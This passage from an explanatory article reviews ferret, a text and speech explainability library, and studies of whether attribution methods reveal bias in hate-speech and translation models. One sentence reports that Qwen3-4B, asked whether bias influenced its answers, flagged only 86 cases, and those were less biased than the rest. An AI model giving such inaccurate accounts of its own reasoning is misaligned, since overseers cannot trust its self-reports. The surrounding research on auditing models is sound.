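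The search took 4.4 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME, and beat every ordinary explainer on both metrics. But it might score well without explaining the model any better. To check, Zhou and Shah replaced the labels with random ones and inserted words or sentences that indicated the new label, so that a model trained on the altered data had to rely on the inserted text. They then measured what share of the inserted words each explainer ranked at the top. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores below come from the original model and are averaged over every possible number of deleted words instead of ferret's ten steps.

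| Explainer | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Inserted single words found | Inserted sentences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Search | 0.74 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Random order | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

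The search performed reasonably well. It found every inserted word in the single-word tests. It came fourth at finding inserted sentences, behind LIME, the gradient and occlusion (which scored 0.72 but is not in the table). It also needed the fewest deletions to change the model's decision, 25% of the words compared with 28% for LIME and 36% for SHAP. When Zhou and Shah added random noise to its rankings, its scores fell only slightly faster than those of the other explainers. They conclude that the search overfits to the model slightly at most and recommend it to practitioners.

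The gradient's results are the most relevant to Attanasio's work. Among the real explainers, it has by far the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, yet it found more of the inserted sentences than SHAP did. A ferret user who saw only those two scores would discard it. Zhou and Shah attribute the discrepancy to a mismatch between the two kinds of test. Its size suggests that the explainers ranked highest by erasure metrics may not be the best at finding what a model has learned to rely on. The same doubt applies to SHAP's win on HateXplain.

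They also prove that some metrics, by definition, give the top score to a particular explainer. This applies to ferret's third faithfulness metric. Occlusion is itself the leave-one-out procedure, so it would score exactly 1 on any text and any model. The metric therefore measures how closely an explainer matches occlusion. That is a poor goal when several words are each enough to produce the prediction, as may have been true of the three slurs in one tweet from the misogyny study.

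Hsia and colleagues think the erasure metrics are unfit as benchmarks, because a researcher can reach a near-perfect score without improving any explanation. Zhou and Shah are more favourable, and much of the difference comes from what each team changed. Hsia and colleagues changed the model but not the explanations. Zhou and Shah changed the explanations for a fixed model, and those that scored better tended to be more useful. Zhou and Shah would still rather judge explanations by demonstrable utility, which means that people who have the explanation do measurably better than people who don't at a real task, such as finding a spurious correlation or auditing a model for fairness.

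### Later versions and the speech extension

Most of the dated releases came in the first year. According to ferret's *History* (2022), version 0.4.0 in September 2022 let all the explainers run on graphics processors and handle texts in batches, and version 0.4.1 in December added Thermostat, a collection of attributions that other researchers had already computed. In June 2026, the newest version on PyPI, the main repository of Python packages, was still 0.4.2. The code last changed on 29 September 2024, according to ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects. By June 2026, pepy.tech's *ferret-xai* page listed 38,941 downloads, 538 of them in the previous 30 days, though these figures include automated downloads.

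Several features planned in the README remain unfinished, including measures of how stable an explanation is and support for models that generate text. The stability measures would have partly delivered the wider set of metrics promised in the ethics statement. Sampling-and-Occlusion, one of the two explainers the misogyny study recommended, is also unfinished, so it has never been tested with ferret's metrics.

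The main addition to ferret since the paper is support for speech. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues, including Attanasio and Hovy, 2023) presents a way to explain classifiers that take a recording as input, for example to work out what a speaker wants a device to do. The team matches each word to its stretch of audio and measures how the prediction changes when that stretch is removed. They also change features of the whole recording, such as prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) or background noise, to test whether the prediction depends on how something was said. They applied the method to two models and two tasks, in English and Italian, and describe the results as preliminary.

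`SpeechBenchmark` is the library's equivalent of `Benchmark` for speech recordings. ferret's *Speech XAI* guide shows how to plot the prediction as a recording gets faster, higher-pitched or more echoing, and how to compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the word-level scores. The guide's example produces those scores by leave-one-out, so the evaluation partly repeats the operation that generated the explanation. The objection about unnatural inputs seems to apply less to changing the speed or pitch of a whole recording, since people do vary in how fast and how high they speak.

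The speech functions may be harder to install than the instructions suggest. The current ferret documentation lists them as an optional part of the latest stable release, but the PyPI description of version 0.4.2 doesn't mention the option. A second documentation site, under the name nlxplain, opens with "What is ferret?" and describes the same library, for both text and audio.

### Newer toolkits

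*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest competitor, a framework from the Technical University of Munich intended to help people with different needs choose an explainer. It includes three datasets and eight explainers, compared with ferret's four. Besides faithfulness and plausibility, it measures complexity, which is lower when an explanation concentrates on a few tokens. It also uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which blank out part of each token's embedding in proportion to the token's score instead of deleting whole words. The soft versions therefore use the sizes of the scores, while ferret's versions use only their ranking. But a classifier isn't trained on partly blanked embeddings or on texts with missing words, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs still applies.

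Like ferret, *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) works with Hugging Face models, but it covers text generation as well as classification and adds concept-based explanations to token attribution. To produce these, it extracts the model's internal activations, learns recurring patterns from them, interprets the patterns as concepts and scores the result. Token attribution can show that "girl" raised the probability of "misogynous", while a concept might show that the model treats "girl", "woman" and "Ann" alike.

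## Whether explanations reveal a biased model

Zhou and Shah would judge explanations by tasks such as auditing a model for fairness, which is the task Attanasio has in mind in his thesis. He starts from the finding that language models learn social bias from their training data. An accurate classifier can still be biased, because developers train it to predict the right labels, while the people who deploy it also need it to treat groups fairly. Explaining its predictions can expose harmful associations, such as the one between "Girl" and abuse, so that developers can correct them before release, but only if the explanations are faithful.

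Attanasio is cautious about what explanations can show. He calls interpretability an aid, describes the quality of explanations as an open research question, and recommends pairing them with human evaluation. His list of possible uses goes a little further and includes "further proof" that a model does not base its decisions on social bias. Showing that bias is absent is harder than finding it. An explanation that highlights "woman" gives a developer something to check, but if the word isn't highlighted in a hundred explanations, the explainer may just have failed to detect its influence.

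### Reducing lexical overfitting

In the thesis, Attanasio also presents Entropy-based Attention Regularization (EAR), a remedy for lexical overfitting that he developed with Nozza, Hovy and his doctoral supervisor, Elena Baralis. If "Girl" gives most of its attention to itself, its representation contains little information about the surrounding context, and the classifier can easily learn to respond to the word alone. EAR trains the model to spread each token's attention more widely.

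The measure of spread is entropy. For token $i$ it is

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, averaged over the attention heads. In a text of four tokens, the entropy would be 0 if the token attended only to itself and about 1.39 if it attended equally to all four. Attanasio first passes the averaged shares through a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into shares adding up to 1. The averages already add up to 1, so the softmax only evens them out, and the range shrinks to between 1.27 and 1.39. During training, the model minimises

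$$L = L_C - \alpha\sum_\ell H^\ell$$

where $L_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, $H^\ell$ is the average entropy of the tokens in layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reward.

Attanasio measured bias on template sentences using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful sentence higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gets 50%. He calculated the AUC separately for the sentences that mention each group term, then averaged the results. For English misogyny, EAR raised the average from 71.0% to 80.1% and slightly improved performance on real tweets. For Italian, the average rose only from 47.3% to 48.6%, which is still no better than guessing.

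The third dataset covers several kinds of hate speech, and 88% of its tweets are hateful. EAR raised the AUC from 69.4% to 74.3% and the weighted F1 score on real tweets from 64.7 to 83.1. The F1 gain is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that labeled every tweet hateful would score 82.8.

EAR's main attraction is that it needs no list of group terms. Kennedy and colleagues had earlier used Sampling-and-Occlusion explanations during training to reduce the importance of listed terms. Their method reached 78.1% in English, but when Attanasio removed "woman" and "women" from its list of 24 terms, its score fell to 68.6%, below that of an ordinary BERT.

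In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) later tested EAR on two collections of online comments. They measured how much a prediction changes when the words for one group replace those for another. They found that EAR reduced this change in six of 12 comparisons on the Jigsaw comments but in only two of 12 on Civil Comments. The English result may therefore not carry over to other data and other measures of bias.

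### Listing suspect words

Attention entropy also yields a list of words that a model may have overfitted to. Attanasio runs an ordinary BERT classifier on its own training tweets and averages the entropy of each word. In the English misogyny data, the ten words with the lowest averages include "girls", "hoe", "p\*ssy", "stupid", "shut" and "trying". Error rates in the misogyny study confirmed that at least one of these, "p\*ssy", points to a real fault. But many of these words appear almost only in misogynous tweets (96% of the time for "shut"), so a simple count of words by label might produce a similar list.

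Attanasio rejects attention maps as explanations in the next chapter of the thesis, but this use of attention is different. To explain a particular prediction, an attention map would have to show which words produced it. Attention entropy describes how much context a word takes in, averaged over heads and many tweets. The averaging smooths out the variation between heads that makes single maps so hard to read.

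The conflict remains, because low entropy is a sign of overfitting only if attention weights show how much the other words contribute to a word's representation, and according to the later chapter they do not, even within one head. The list is best treated as guesses to check. Attanasio similarly calls it a starting point for debugging and warns readers not to treat it as complete.

### Pronouns in machine translation

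*A Tale of Pronouns* (Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2023) uses explanations to study bias in translation. Spanish and German usually mark the gender of an occupation, while English usually does not. In "The mechanic fixed the problem for the editor and she charged a thousand dollars", the mechanic is a woman, so the Spanish should be "la mecánica". Flan-T5, a language model trained to follow instructions, used the masculine "el mecánico".

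The researchers tested Flan-T5 and a similar model, mT0, on WinoMT, a benchmark of sentences with two occupations and one pronoun. Both models tended to default to masculine forms. When mT0 translated into Spanish, it chose the right gender for 86% of men in stereotypically female occupations but for only 12% of women in stereotypically male ones.

To find out why, they scored how much the English pronoun contributed to the translated occupation. They used Integrated Gradients, which two of the four researchers, Attanasio and Nozza, had judged unfaithful a year earlier. They kept only the size of each score, so the puzzling negative scores of the misogyny study could not recur.

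The researchers report that the models gave the pronoun about 14% less weight when mistranslating a woman's occupation than when translating it correctly. However, the caption of the table with these figures defines a negative number as a higher score in *wrong* translations, which would reverse the finding. Either the caption or the text must be mistaken. The scores are also hard to interpret on their own, because the first word of each sentence, "The", which the researchers included as a control, scored higher than the pronoun in nine of the 16 groups they compared.

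To fix this, they started Flan-T5's prompt with four correct translations, chosen from sentences where the pronoun had received little weight. They compared this with using four random examples. In the table, the gender gap is the difference in performance between male and female referents, and the stereotype gap is the difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Both should be close to zero.

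| Examples in the prompt | Language | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Spanish | 65.1 | 7.2 | 35.1 |
| Random | Spanish | 68.9 | 4.1 | 22.2 |
| Chosen by attribution | Spanish | 72.2 | 2.1 | 19.6 |
| None | German | 67.5 | 2.3 | −1.2 |
| Random | German | 67.4 | 5.5 | 24.4 |
| Chosen by attribution | German | 69.8 | 2.3 | −10.4 |

In Spanish, accuracy rose by 7.1 points, but random examples alone account for 3.8 of them, so the explanations added at most 3.3. Each example contains a second occupation of unknown gender, which the researchers tried translating in three ways. The comparison somewhat favors the chosen examples because the researchers report the best of the three for them but only one for the random examples. In German, the chosen examples improved accuracy and left the gender gap unchanged, while the stereotype gap grew in the opposite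 direction.

The remedy is still useful evidence because the researchers judged it by the translations, not by how convincing the explanations looked. But judging it this way gives little evidence of whether the explanations are faithful, since an explanation that misdescribes the model's reasoning could still happen to pick out helpful examples.

### A larger test on hate speech

Wang and colleagues tested whether explanations help to find biased predictions, choose the fairest of several models, and reduce bias during training. They used comments that mention race, gender or religion, and 16 variants of common explainers. Their models included BERT and RoBERTa, which they trained as classifiers, and three text-generating models from the Llama and Qwen families, which they asked whether a comment was toxic.

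For each comment, they swapped the group words, for example replacing "Muslim" with "Christian", and recorded how far the probability of the original label moved. They call this change individual unfairness. They then took the largest attribution score on any group word, ignoring signs, and calculated its correlation with individual unfairness. A high correlation means the explainer can pick out biased predictions. The table gives some results for race on Civil Comments. "Size" and "mean" are two ways of reducing the many numbers for a token to a single score.

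| Explainer | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, size | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

These results conflict with the advice from the misogyny study. SHAP, which Attanasio and his co-authors recommended there, does poorly here, while the plain gradient and attention, which they rejected, do well on BERT. The results do not directly refute that advice, because Wang and colleagues tested KernelSHAP, a different version of SHAP from the one used in the misogyny study, and did not test Sampling-and-Occlusion. But they do show how much a method's performance depends on details such as the choice between size and mean. Bastings and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion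 with planted words, finding that configurations other researchers had dismissed could outperform the ones those researchers preferred.

The gradient identifies biased predictions by Qwen3-4B better than its correlation of 0.32 suggests. Wang and colleagues split 4,000 predictions in half by the size of the gradient on the group words. Swapping those words changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with larger gradients and 0.09 in the other half. When they prompted Qwen3-4B to report whether bias had influenced its answers, it reported bias in only 86 cases, and those were less biased than the rest.

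Some of the gradient's success may have little to do with group words. When a model is almost certain of its answer, all its gradients tend to be small and swapping any word tends to change little, so confidence alone could produce a correlation between the two. Wang and colleagues found that raw scores worked better than normalised ones, as one would expect if confidence played a part. Comparing group words with other words in the same comments would help settle this.

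The researchers also checked whether explainers that scored as more faithful on erasure tests were better at finding bias, and found no clear link. On BERT, the DecompX method had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency, yet its correlation with individual unfairness was 0.40, well below that of attention. Erasure tests cover every word in a comment, but an auditor may care about only one or two. These results are a reason not to choose an explainer for a bias audit by its ferret scores, but they don't refute Attanasio's requirement that explanations be faithful, because erasure tests measure faithfulness imperfectly.

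Explanations were much less useful for choosing between models. Wang and colleagues ranked several versions of each model by average attribution on group words, then compared the ranking with each version's individual unfairness on new comments. No explainer consistently did as well as swapping words in a validation set of 200 to 500 comments, which ranked the versions of Qwen3-4B perfectly. The researchers suggest that methods for reducing bias also change the attributions, so that scores from different versions are no longer comparable.

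Explanations did better as a training signal. Wang and colleagues penalised high attribution on group words during training, which reduced several kinds of unfairness with little loss of accuracy. When they applied the penalty to Integrated Gradients in BERT, for example, the gap between the two racial groups in the share of toxic comments missed fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%.

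A simpler method, which needs no explanations, adds copies of the training comments with the group words swapped. For race, this reduced BERT's individual unfairness to 0.55 points, compared with 1.47 for a penalty on gradients multiplied by inputs. Combining the two methods reduced it to 0.001. But in the main results, training on swapped copies widened the racial gap in missed toxic comments from 10.0 to 18.5 points, so neither method is better on every measure.

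Penalising attributions could also hide a model's bias from the explainer. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the first test on the models they had trained this way. Occlusion and most explainers that use gradient size still identified biased predictions, but attention became much less reliable, especially when the penalty had targeted attention.

A small study in the same paper gives some support to Attanasio's advice to involve people. Annotators saw explanations of 48 predictions and rated how much each one seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation with individual unfairness of 0.43 when the explanations used unsigned occlusion scores and 0.40 when they used attention. The correlation was only 0.12 for the explanations annotators found easiest to interpret, which used the size of gradients multiplied by inputs. An explanation that people find clear may therefore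 not help them detect bias, which is consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausibility.

### Explainers that treat groups differently

An audit could also go wrong if the explainer works better for one group than for another. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested for this with six explainers from ferret and five language models. Much of their data consists of sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". They scored the explanations on seven metrics of faithfulness, complexity and robustness, and compared the scores for the two genders.

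Of 5,040 comparisons, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation, the conventional threshold for a small effect. The difference reached that size in 59% of the comparisons for SHAP and 49% of those for Integrated Gradients. Training BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on balanced sentence pairs did not help; more than 80% of those runs still showed significant differences. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the explainers themselves contribute to the disparity.

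The results on the balanced pairs may have another explanation. The models had to identify the gender in a sentence, which a model could do by detecting feminine words and answering "male" when there are none. Deleting "she" would then change its answer, but deleting "he" would not. Comprehensiveness would differ between the genders even with a perfect explainer, although the model would be equally accurate for both. The results give this explanation some support. For a given model, the explainers often agreed on which gender had the better faithfulness scores, and Dhaini and colleagues attribute the direction of the difference mainly to the model.

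Either way, an auditor should not assume that a metric means the same thing for both groups. A low comprehensiveness score for sentences about men could reflect a worse explainer or a model that handles those sentences differently.

### Auditing by behaviour alone

An auditor can test for bias without explanations by comparing error rates between groups or by swapping names and group words. These tests measure unequal treatment directly, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Wang and colleagues used one of these tests as the standard for judging the explainers. Occlusion is similar to the swap test, except that it removes a group word instead of replacing it, so its high correlation with individual unfairness is unsurprising. If the auditor already knows which words to test, swapping them is usually simpler and safer than using an explainer.

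Explanations can suggest which words to test when the auditor doesn't know. For example, an auditor probably wouldn't think to swap "kitchen" for another room in "Ann is in the kitchen" before seeing the word highlighted in an explanation. In the misogyny study, the explanation of one tweet raised a suspicion about a slur, and the error rate on other tweets confirmed it.

Evidence that explainers can find unexpected words comes mostly from experiments with planted shortcuts, such as those of Bastings and colleagues. The planted words decided the label, while a real social bias may shift the probability only a little and may involve many words. Wang and colleagues used real comments but supplied the group words in advance. A list of five gendered pronouns worked about as well as the full vocabulary of 222 words per gender, so the list need not be complete, but someone still had to know to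 look for gender.

An auditor could also search for unknown words without an explainer, by calculating the false-positive rate for every common word in a test set. This requires enough human-labelled posts containing each word. An explainer doesn't need labels or a large number of posts, so an auditor can run it on new posts, or on a single post whose author is appealing its removal.
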